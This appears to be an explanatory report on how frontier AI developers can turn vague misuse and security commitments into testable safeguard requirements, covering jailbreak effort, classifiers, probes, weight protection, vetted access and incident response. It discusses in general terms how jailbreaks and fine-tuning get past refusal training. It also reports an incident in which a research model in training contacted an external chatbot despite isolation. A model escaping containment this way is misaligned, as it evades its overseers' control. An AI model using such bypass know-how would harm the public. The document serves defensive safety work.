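*Attacker effort*, measured in hours or money, distinguishes weak safeguards from strong ones. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although attackers still broke every system. The models would have failed a requirement of absolute prevention both before and after this 42-fold increase. FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. It found that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject area tested, and estimated that finding a universal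 jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way would probably cost more than $14,000.

Such figures depend heavily on the attacker. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and found that real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold for some models. Effort also falls once people share jailbreaks, because one that took the first attacker 200 hours may take the next a minute to copy from a forum. It's also unclear from the hours alone whether an attacker would give up. Clymer and colleagues suggest comparing the time spent on jailbreaking with the time the model's help would save. That works for someone who could eventually succeed without the model, but a novice who couldn't has reason to persist much longer.

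*Risk relative to a baseline* compares the danger with the model to the danger without it. Researchers can measure part of this directly by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how well they do on a harmless substitute task. The result depends on which tools the developer counts as ordinary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using inconsistent baselines and warns that shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected across the industry.

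Suppose a standard lets each new model raise the risk by up to 10% over the level just before its release. After ten releases that each raise it by the full 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) its starting level, even though every developer has met the standard. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI uses one, the tools available in 2021, to decide whether a model reaches its High threshold for biology. But when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, which changes with every release.

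*A cap on absolute risk* limits the expected harm itself. Clymer and colleagues call the limit T and suggest that a developer could express it as expected deaths per year or as financial damage. Only this kind of standard directly addresses whether the danger is acceptable, and it allows comparison with other dangers. It also depends on quantities that nobody can observe well. In a simple invented case:

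expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success

If there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people, the expected number of deaths is one per year. If there are really 200 attempts, it is ten, and no amount of red-teaming would reveal that the estimate of attempts was wrong. The expected value also doesn't distinguish between one death every year and an attack that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years.

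The last two standards are easy to confuse. Clymer and colleagues write in one place that the assistant must not "pose" risk above T and in another that it must not "increase" risk above T. Their calculation subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, so T limits only the risk the assistant adds. A developer that copies the cap should say so explicitly. If the cap applied to total risk, and other sources already exceeded T, no safeguard could satisfy it.

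### R1 to R3 in full

The hypothetical developer can now rewrite its three requirements. The numbers below are invented for illustration, except the $30,000, which comes from Clymer and colleagues, and the figure of 50 people, which comes from California law.

| | R1: weapons help | R2: theft of the weights | R3: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague version | Our products must not give novices sustained help with biological weapons | Criminals must not be able to steal our weights | We close bypasses promptly |
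| Harm | A biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Outsiders run the model without its safeguards | A novice uses a known bypass to get the help R1 rules out |
| Actor | One person with no laboratory training, up to $30,000 and 200 hours to spend on getting past the safeguards | A criminal group of up to eight skilled people, with $500,000, six months and one bribed employee | Anyone who learns of the bypass |
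| Products | The app, the API and every customer's product that uses the API | Every machine that stores or runs the weights, including backups and rented servers | Same as R1 |
| Stage | From the first outside user until the model's withdrawal | From the start of training until deletion of the last copy | Same as R1 |
| Standard | Getting usable answers to 10 of 50 test questions takes more than 200 hours | The group never obtains the weights | The bypass stops working on every product within 72 hours of the first report or alert |
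| Assumptions | Novices do not pool accounts; customers do not resell access; R2 holds | No state helps the group; no second employee takes a bribe | Whoever finds a bypass reports it, or monitoring detects its use |
| Failure | One tester or user gets 10 usable answers within 200 hours on any product | Testers with these resources, or real thieves, copy the weights to a machine the developer does not control; or the access logs have a gap of more than a day | One bypass still works on one product after 72 hours |

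R1 measures attacker effort. Its 200-hour figure is based on an actor who gives the project 15 hours a week for three months, or about 195 hours. R1 does not cover people who persist for longer, so the developer has to count them as residual risk. "Usable" also needs a definition. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). The developer might count anything above 0.5 as usable.

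This is a demanding version of R1. The longest time Davies gives is seven hours, so every system he describes would fail on those figures. The developer could reasonably count the time attackers lose when it bans their accounts, as Clymer and colleagues do in their testers' totals. If the total is still below 200 hours, the developer has found a shortfall it could have missed under the vague version. It must then add safeguards, offer the model to fewer people, or lower the figure and defend the change.

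R2 requires absolute prevention, but only against a particular group. It includes the bribed employee to settle the question raised by Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Copying the weights counts as failure even if the thieves never use them, because RAND describes weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, which an attacker could exploit directly. R2 includes the gap in the logs because a company that can't tell whether a theft happened shouldn't be able to report that none did.

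The developer could instead have written R2 as a security level. *Safety Security Framework*, a document hosted by METR, calls for protection that meets at least the security goals of SL3 on RAND's five-step scale. A shared scale makes companies easier to compare, and each company no longer has to invent its own criminal group. But an auditor might check the recommended controls one by one without anyone trying to break in, so the developer would still need to specify what counts as failure.

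R3 is a deadline, and the most important choice is when the clock starts. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a control system that stops the output of OpenAI's research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. Anyone could test that limit by timing it. The same report covers an incident on 20 September in which a model in training got a question out to an external chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A deadline that runs from the stop command would leave out nearly all of that time. R3 therefore runs from the first report or alert, so it includes the time the developer takes to decide to stop.

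The wording of a deadline also matters. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. A company that only aims for 30 minutes has not broken a commitment if an alert takes 40.

The developer also has to define "bypass." If R3 covered only universal jailbreaks, staff could leave a narrower one open indefinitely. AI Frontiers argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous, citing an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. For R3, a bypass could be any method that gets a usable answer to even one of the 50 questions. Most bypasses would then start the time limit in R3 without breaking R1. One that yields ten answers within 200 hours breaks R1 immediately, and R1 remains broken even if a quick repair limits the damage.

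The 72-hour deadline is a placeholder. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to bring a rising risk back under control, and describe that figure as an arbitrary stand-in for the time the developer would need. Their developer also retrains its models on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A real company should base its deadline on how quickly it can safely repair a filter and how much harm a novice could do in the meantime.

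### Vague words or false precision

AI Lab Watch calls OpenAI's standard for High models "super vague". It objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability at any level, so the phrase gives no information specific to High models. It also finds no indication of how much assurance would be enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the same problem when it refers to "acceptable" risk, as does *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which proposes arguments that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

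OpenAI's procedure makes the phrase a little more specific. For each safeguard, the company is supposed to choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold it must meet. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. But the framework doesn't include the thresholds for individual safeguards or explain how OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient together, so outsiders can't identify a failure unless OpenAI announces it.

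The main defence of such wording is that no one knows enough to justify exact numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes complete risk models as extremely difficult to develop and recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios. In comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, GovAI argues that developers should not decide whether to deploy a model by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds, and that the guidance should consider other kinds of threshold, such as capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

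This is a strong argument against relying on a cap on absolute risk. In the invented calculation above, a bad guess about the number of attempts changed the answer tenfold, and a developer under commercial pressure could easily guess low. Clymer and colleagues propose such a cap, but their inputs come partly from surveys of experts.

Weak risk models can't justify leaving out every number that an engineer could fail to meet. A developer doesn't need a model of worldwide terrorism to measure how long a tester took to get ten answers, or to check whether a filter was repaired by its deadline or a hired team stole the model weights. OpenAI can promise a stop within 35 seconds despite uncertainty about what its models might do.

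Meeting a measurable target doesn't guarantee that anyone is safer. A developer could pass the 200-hour test and still add an unacceptable amount of risk, for instance because far more people are trying to misuse the model than it assumed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and that risk thresholds can help set capability thresholds. The invented developer can treat safeguards the same way. It makes a rough estimate of the risk, uses it to choose the 200 hours, and publishes the reasoning along with the figure. Critics can then challenge the estimate while the engineers work to a target that doesn't change with every new estimate.

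A general phrase such as "acceptable risk" is still useful above the numbers, because some dangers won't fit any test the developer wrote in advance. It works best as a reason to do more than the numbers require. If a red team gets its ten answers from the app in 150 hours, the developer has failed R1, even if its leadership considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer may later lower the requirement to 100 hours, but anyone who compares the two versions will see that it did so after failing the test.

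## Choosing technical safeguards for each requirement

The rewritten R1 is violated if a novice gets ten usable answers within 200 hours. An engineer can test that, but still has to decide whether to retrain the model, add a filter or close suspicious accounts. OpenAI has published a short procedure for making such choices.

### OpenAI's selection procedure

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI selects safeguards for each deployment in four steps:

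1. List the plausible ways in which the severe harm could come about in that deployment.
2. For each of them, find safeguards that would address it, including ones that nobody has built yet.
3. Choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works.
4. Set an efficacy threshold, the result that the safeguard must reach on that measure.

OpenAI starts this work when a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal decision that it has done so. Starting early leaves more safeguards available, because a developer can't filter the training data of a model it has already trained.

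For R1, the list from step one would include a novice with an app account, a novice with direct access to the API, and a novice using another company's product built on the API. For the last route, the developer might filter harmful answers on its own servers, where the other company can't leave the filter out. The developer could measure the share of harmful test answers that the filter blocks and set the threshold at 95%.

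OpenAI goes through these steps separately for malicious users and for a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm by itself. For malicious users, it wants at least one of three claims to hold for every plausible known route to severe harm. It gives examples of safeguards and evidence for each claim, shortened here:

| Claim | Safeguards that could support it | Evidence that could test it |
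|---|---|---|
| *Robustness:* users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model | Training the model to refuse; removing specific knowledge; steering the model's internal activity as it runs; training it to resist jailbreaks | Red-teaming, scored by success for given resources; how common jailbreaks were in past deployments; jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
| *Usage monitoring:* if the model does help, monitors stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Models that check requests, answers and patterns of use; automatic blocking; human investigators; bans; contact with law enforcement | Red-teaming of each monitor; how fast staff detect and act; time taken to repair a known jailbreak; how many accounts a tester can open undetected |
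| *Trust-based access:* the people who get access will not use it to cause the harm | Release to gradually wider groups; identity checks; limits that differ between users | Careful monitoring for abuse as the group of users widens |

Monitoring is a fallback for when robustness fails, but OpenAI accepts "one or more" of the claims for each route, so a route could depend on robustness alone. The hypothetical developer would be wiser to require two claims per route. Trust-based access has the least evidence to support it. OpenAI suggests only one test for it, which identifies untrustworthy users after they have gained access.

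OpenAI says these entries are illustrations, some of which need more research, and does not promise to use any of them for a given launch. Even so, they are more specific than what most companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's review of twelve companies, gave OpenAI the highest grade, 75%, for describing what its safeguards against misuse must achieve, because of its three claims. No company scored above 10% for measurable targets, and none had published anything like "jailbreak success rate must be <1%".

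The procedure replaced an older method that OpenAI now calls flawed, in which the company repeated its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with the safeguards switched on. A low score on such a test may only show that the model declines a direct question, which is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop someone with 200 hours to find a way around the refusal.

### Two ways to sort safeguards

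A developer that works through one route at a time can overlook a whole kind of safeguard, so it helps to have a checklist. The AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by purpose into the three kinds named in its five steps: system safeguards for people who have access, access safeguards to keep people out, and maintenance safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts them into five classes by how they work:

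- *Capability limitation* keeps dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model.
- *Behavioural alignment* trains the model not to use the abilities it has for harm.
- *Detection and intervention* finds dangerous use and responds to it, for instance by blocking an answer.
- *Access control* restricts who can use the model, which abilities they can reach and what the model itself can connect to.
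- *Supporting ecosystem* measures help governments and other outsiders to defend themselves.

Sorting some likely safeguards both ways shows where each list has gaps:

| Safeguard | AI Security Institute | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | System | Capability limitation |
| Refusal training | System | Behavioural alignment |
| Screening questions and answers | System | Detection and intervention |
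| Closing an abuser's account | Access | Detection and intervention |
| Checking users' identity | Access | Access control |
| Retraining on new jailbreaks | Maintenance | Behavioural alignment |
| Helping DNA suppliers to screen orders | None | Supporting ecosystem |
| Protecting the weights from theft | None | None |

The last row matters most for the invented developer. The Forum leaves out organisational security and the Institute excludes theft of the model, so neither list includes a safeguard designed for R2. Screening DNA orders is also easy to forget because the developer doesn't control it, but it could stop an attack even if every safeguard on the model had failed.

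### Changing what the model knows and does

*Data filtering* removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter has two stages. First, a word search keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was more than 90% of the total. A small trained model can then check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. This check took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

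The researchers tested the models with harmless stand-ins for questions about hazardous biology. The filtered models did badly on these but showed no loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The filtering remained effective through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Protections added after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

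When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information along with the question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it, so a novice who had found the right papers could still ask for help understanding them. The Forum adds that a model may work out a dangerous method by combining harmless facts, and a frontier model is likely to be much better at this than the small models in that study. Much of the relevant biology also has good uses, and a model that has learned nothing about pathogens is of little use to someone developing a vaccine.

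A developer that discovers the danger after training can try *unlearning*, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. The Forum still considers it exploratory because a modest amount of fine-tuning may restore the knowledge.

*Refusal training* changes a model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. A newly trained model may answer almost anything, so the developer trains it to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. People or other AI models then compare several answers to the same question, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward in further training to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

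Training a model to refuse harmful requests stops direct requests and many known jailbreaks, and adds almost no computation when the model runs. But the model still has the knowledge, and a new jailbreak may get it out. Further training can make refusals considerably more reliable. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. Refusals are easier to bypass for someone who can fine-tune the model. The Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the training. Developers can keep training the model against new jailbreaks, but if they do this too much, it starts to decline ordinary medical questions.

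### Checking what passes through

A *classifier* is a model that sorts things into categories, here harmful and harmless text. An input classifier checks the user's question, and an output classifier checks the answer. The quickest way to make one is to give an ordinary language model written instructions, which the developer can change at any time. Each check uses computing power and makes the user wait. A smaller model uses less computing power but is less accurate. A specially trained model takes longer to build but usually runs faster and uses less computing power. It can check an answer while the main model is still writing and cut it off partway, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do.

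Classifiers that check one exchange at a time have trouble detecting a harmful project split into questions that look harmless separately or come from different accounts. One advantage of output classifiers over input classifiers is that the answer has to be readable to help a novice, however strange the question was.

A *linear probe* is a much simpler classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it writes an answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed factor and adds up the results:

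score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations. The developer finds the factors w₁ to wₙ and the constant b by training on examples of harmful and harmless activity. A high score means the model's internal activity resembles the harmful examples. The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds very little computation or delay. It can also raise an alarm when the text looks innocent.

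A probe's performance depends on details of its design, such as how it combines the scores of individual tokens. If 20 harmful tokens in a 1,000-token answer score 0.95 each and the rest score 0.05, the average is only 0.068, so a probe that averages over the answer would probably miss them. A probe that uses the highest score would catch them, but it would also flag a harmless answer in which a single token happened to score high. The developer generally has to retrain its probes for each new version of the model, and the probes may fail on activity unlike their training examples.

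In *account-level monitoring*, software looks for patterns in a user's requests over days or weeks, and staff review the suspicious cases and close accounts. This can uncover a project that no single request would reveal. Human reviewers are better at ambiguous cases than most automatic checks, but they are slow, and the developer can't hire enough to read everything. The developer also has to keep records of what people ask, which many users would rather it didn't. A banned user may come back under another name, so monitoring works poorly unless the developer has some check on who opens an account.

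### How much three layers miss

Developers combine these safeguards because each of them lets something through. Suppose that an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, so that one failing doesn't make it more likely that another will, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

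If the same attempts defeat all three, the share is 10%, and the developer might as well have built only one of them.

The truth will usually be somewhere in between, and even a small shared weakness can spoil the result. Say that 1% of attempts use a method that defeats all three safeguards, and that failures are independent for the other 99%. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 9.1% of the attempts that don't use the method. The share that gets through is now

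0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107, or 1.07%,

which is more than ten times the independent figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared weakness. A fourth safeguard that also misses 10% but has the same weakness would reduce the share only to 1.01%. If its failures were unrelated to the others', the share would fall to 0.11%. Even a poor safeguard that missed half of all attempts would bring it down to 0.54%, as long as it failed for different reasons. When a developer has three text filters already, it should therefore prefer a mediocre safeguard of another kind to a fourth good text filter.

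Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. A classifier built by prompting a second copy of the main model may be a poor complement to refusal training, because the copy may make the same mistakes as the model. A probe uses the model's internal activations instead of text, and account monitoring uses a user's history instead of a single exchange. Data filtering limits what the model learns in training, so the model can reveal less harmful information if the other safeguards fail.

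O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence for combining different kinds of safeguards. They paired data filtering with *circuit breaking*, which is applied after training and disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering could not protect against an attacker who supplied the missing information in the prompt, but circuit breaking gave some protection. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the information, they defeated every defence they tested. Attackers can also combine different methods, so a developer that tests each safeguard only against the attack it was built for will overestimate how much protection the safeguards give together.

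OpenAI similarly learned from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models in its research systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It now also monitors all internal use of models that have tools. Because monitoring examines what a model does rather than limiting what it can reach, it can still work when the isolation has a flaw.

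All these percentages assume a fixed mix of attempts, but an attacker who discovers the shared weakness will use it every time. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2% for that account, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Account monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the chance of success even if it never detects a harmful answer.

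### Safeguards for R1

The invented developer can now choose a set for R1. The thresholds are again made up:

| Safeguard | Efficacy threshold | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | With refusals switched off, the model gives usable answers to no more than 25 of the 50 test questions | Help with documents that the user supplies |
| Refusal training | The model refuses 95% of a stored set of jailbreak attempts | New jailbreaks |
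| Output classifier on the developer's servers | It blocks 95% of harmful test answers, and no more than 0.1% of ordinary biology answers | Projects made up of harmless-looking parts |
| Probe | It flags at least half of the harmful answers that the output classifier misses | Activity unlike the probe's training examples |
| Account monitoring | It suspends a tester's account within 20 blocked requests | Users who open many accounts |

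The probe's threshold seems low because it applies only to the harmful answers that the classifier misses. A probe that caught 95% of all harmful answers would add nothing if the classifier missed the same 5%. By setting the threshold this way, the developer measures how much the two safeguards' failures differ instead of assuming that they do.

All five safeguards protect the app, the API and customers' products, provided that the developer runs them itself. Account monitoring is the weakest on customers' products, because when thousands of people use a product through one API account, the developer can't tell one persistent novice from a crowd of curious students. The developer could require customers to send a separate ID for each user, or accept having only four safeguards for those products.

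The developer also has to decide which features to leave out. If customers could fine-tune the model, one of them could undo its refusal training, by accident or on purpose. The Forum suggests screening customers' training examples and comparing the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. The invented developer doesn't offer fine-tuning for this model, so it loses some business but removes a route from its list.

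The five thresholds are targets for the engineers who build each part. Meeting all of them wouldn't prove that R1 holds, so the developer still needs people to attack the finished product for 200 hours.

### Safeguards for R2

The criminals in R2 have $500,000, six months and one bribed employee. They could break in over the network, have the employee copy the weights, or look for a badly protected copy on a backup or a rented server. OpenAI uses much the same method for security as for misuse, starting from the relevant threats, and lists the controls it requires for models at its High level. Several of them fit these routes:

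- *Against a break-in:* OpenAI divides its network into separate parts, so that an intruder in one doesn't automatically reach the next. Staff log in with more than one proof of identity from devices that the company manages.
- *Against the bribed employee:* staff get access only to what their job requires, and several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure.
- *Against a forgotten copy:* the company encrypts data and vets its suppliers.
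- *Against thieves who go unnoticed:* on-call staff monitor security logs around the clock.

For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI added stricter isolation and encrypted the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

The hypothetical developer assumes that at most one employee will take a bribe, so it can have its systems release the weights only after two people approve. Bribing one employee is then not enough to get the weights, but the control still fails if a careless colleague approves every request. Encryption protects the weights in a stolen backup, but the machines that run the model have to decrypt them, so the developer needs other protection on those machines.

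A cap on outgoing data would help protect a model's weights, because the weights are a very large file and the model's answers are short. If the weights take up two terabytes and the developer limits the machines that hold them to sending one megabyte per second, a thief needs at least 23 days to copy everything over the network. This gives the people who watch the logs more than three weeks to notice the theft, though the cap doesn't prevent it.

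A developer that lists its controls still needs to state what they must achieve. OpenAI describes its controls for High models in detail, but Stelling and colleagues gave its security targets only 10%, the lowest grade they report, because it didn't specify how much protection would be sufficient. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for stating which attackers must be highly unlikely to get the weights and tying its measures to those statements. Google DeepMind scored 75% for using RAND's security levels. R2 has the form that the researchers reward, since it specifies the attackers before any controls are chosen.

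### Blocked work, delay and computing

Safeguards against novices also get in the way of students, doctors and vaccine researchers. A better classifier can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why (Wybitul, 2025, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*). A system that considers only the content will refuse some legitimate requests and let some harmful ones through. Wybitul proposes allowing verified users to make a wider range of requests. Vetted access would then serve partly to restore legitimate uses that other safeguards block.

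Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags when the requests it looks for are rare. Suppose the invented developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 belong to real attempts to build a weapon. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests will produce 90 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 500 is correct. If the developer blocks every flagged request, it will turn away tens of thousands of legitimate requests a day to stop 90 harmful ones.

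Developers commonly check requests in stages, running a cheap classifier on everything and sending only the flagged requests to a better one. Suppose the better classifier costs 200 times as much per request, clears 98% of the false flags and, like the cheap one, catches 90% of the real attempts. The developer then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests a day instead of 50,000, and the two stages together cost about 1% as much as running the better classifier on everything.

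But the developer now stops only 81 of the 100 real attempts. In the earlier calculation, any one of three safeguards could block an attempt, so an attacker had to get past all three. Here the developer blocks a request only if both classifiers flag it, so an attacker has to fool only one. Checking in stages saves money and blocks fewer legitimate users, but it weakens the safeguard. A developer that counted the two classifiers as two layers would badly underestimate its risk.

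OpenAI monitors its research models in stages. Detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. Even with this staging, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. After the Hugging Face incident, the company also paused some training for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and security, and wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

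Safeguards can also hinder work that protects people. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their vulnerabilities. An attacker with a different model might exploit any flaw they leave open. In biology, a filter that stops a novice may also slow a laboratory working on a treatment. The output classifier for R1 therefore has two thresholds, one for the harmful answers it must block and one for the ordinary biology it must let through. With only the first threshold, an engineer could pass the test by blocking every question about biology.

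### Why released weights rule out most of these choices

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This lets researchers study and adapt models they could never afford to train, but it removes most of the safeguards for R1. Anyone who downloads the model, like anyone who steals a copy, can run it without the output classifier or the probe, and needs no account. The Forum notes that a company building a product on the model can add its own filters, but someone who wants a weapon won't add them.

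R2 becomes meaningless once anyone can download the weights, since no one needs to steal them. R3 becomes impossible to meet, because the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot recall the copies that people already have. OpenAI's framework says that releasing the weights can make an earlier safeguards report inapplicable, and it calls for capability tests that include fine-tuning.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer has built into the weights. Refusal training is a poor choice because very few examples can be enough to undo it. Data filtering lasts much longer, and O'Brien and colleagues call it a promising layer of defence for open models. But any user can supply documents to a model on their own machine, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

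R1 describes a novice with $30,000, who might not manage such an attack. But if the weights are released, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy online for the novice to download. The developer would have to rewrite R1 for the most capable person willing to do that, and filtering the training data would be its only durable safeguard against that person. The same applies if R2 fails and the thieves share the stolen weights, so even a developer that never intends to publish its weights has a reason to filter its training data.

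## Organisational safeguards and upkeep after release

The invented developer has chosen technical safeguards for R1 and R2 but has nothing yet for R3, which requires it to close a bypass on every product within 72 hours of the first report or alert. Software can help, but someone still has to read an outsider's report, judge whether the bypass is real and perhaps switch off a feature that customers pay for. R2 also depends partly on people, because staff have to approve each release of the weights.

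### Working back from 72 hours

To derive safeguards for R3, the developer can ask what might use up the time.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists several ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity outside its own platforms. The invented developer needs similar *reporting channels*, all leading to one queue so that reports are less likely to sit unread. If a customer-support agent takes two days to pass on an email about a bypass, only 24 of the 72 hours remain.

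Staff then have to sort the reports by urgency, or *triage* them. The developer's scale can use the 50 test questions from R1:

| Level | Finding | First action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bypass yields ten or more usable answers, or it yields at least one and is already public | Withdraw the affected feature within 4 hours of confirming the bypass |
| 2 | It yields one to nine usable answers and is not public | Start a repair at once |
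| 3 | Nobody has got a usable answer from it yet | Try to reproduce it within 12 hours, then close the report or raise its level |

Level 3 has a time limit because a vague report may turn out to describe a real bypass, in which case the 72 hours have already started.

The report might also arrive outside working hours. If the team works from nine to five on weekdays, a report sent at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours, which leaves eight hours for the repair. The developer therefore needs an *on-call team*. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

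The team can divide the 72 hours into smaller deadlines, for instance 12 hours to reproduce the bypass, 4 to decide what to do, 32 to build and test a fix, and 12 to install it on every product. This leaves 12 hours in reserve.

Some repairs will take longer, so the on-call lead needs *authority to withdraw a feature* without asking anyone. If no repair is working at hour 60, the lead switches the feature off. This stops the bypass from working, which is all R3 requires. The developer can therefore meet the deadline however hard the repair is, as long as it is willing to lose the feature for a while. Less drastic measures may be enough at first. In 2024 Anthropic planned to strengthen the safety instructions in a model's prompt whenever it couldn't repair a jailbreak immediately. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that developers prepare a range of such corrections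 for deployed models, up to an emergency shutdown.

Deciding to stop can take longer than stopping, as in OpenAI's incident of 20 September, when work continued long after the alert. According to 日本時事新聞, the system OpenAI described in November stops training automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits a research run better than a public product, where a false alarm could cut off thousands of customers, so the invented developer leaves the decision to stop to the on-call lead.

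OpenAI's published account of its incident response covers most of these parts. Its teams assess severity, investigate the cause, contain the damage and work on a longer-term solution, and they may hold a review afterwards. The account doesn't include a repair deadline, and neither did Anthropic's 2024 plan for "rapid response". Without a deadline, a company could follow its procedure correctly and still leave a bypass open for a month.

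### Vetted access

Strict safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Developers increasingly respond with *vetted access*, in which they check a customer, relax some safeguards for them and add other oversight to compensate. Anthropic's 2024 plan called vetting a "compensating control" and based it on the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the proposed use.

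OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the steps for an organisation:

1. The organisation submits a form. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the business, and OpenAI decides whether it is eligible and suitable.
2. OpenAI approves it for Blue, Red or both. Red requires a separate approval, and the GPT-6 Cyber model requires a further one.
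3. An administrator turns on access for particular staff or internal projects. Access stays off until then, even after approval.
4. The organisation names a person to run the first task and another to review it.

The tiers differ in which safeguards OpenAI relaxes. In shortened form:

| Access | General models | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but usual safeguards on Astra | None |
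| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on Astra as well | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, and they can no longer sign in with a password. An account that gets fewer refusals is more attractive to thieves, so it needs better protection than an ordinary one. Organisations with Red access must use a central login system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. OpenAI also forbids customers to build Daybreak into products for other people, because it would not know who those people were.

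In biology, OpenAI relies on vetting even more heavily. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained this research model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also left out the automatic monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its main models. Before granting access, OpenAI checks whether an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses the model. Afterwards, it looks for misuse using classifiers, account-level signals and, where available, specialist reviewers. It can also restrict or revoke access.

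GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is somewhat better than GPT-5.5 at finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (53% against 44%) and slightly worse at a set of virology problems (51% against 54%), so much of the added risk probably comes from its answering more readily. The release therefore depends mainly on trust-based access, the least tested of OpenAI's three claims. Monitoring after the event can end an abuser's access only once the model has already given them answers.

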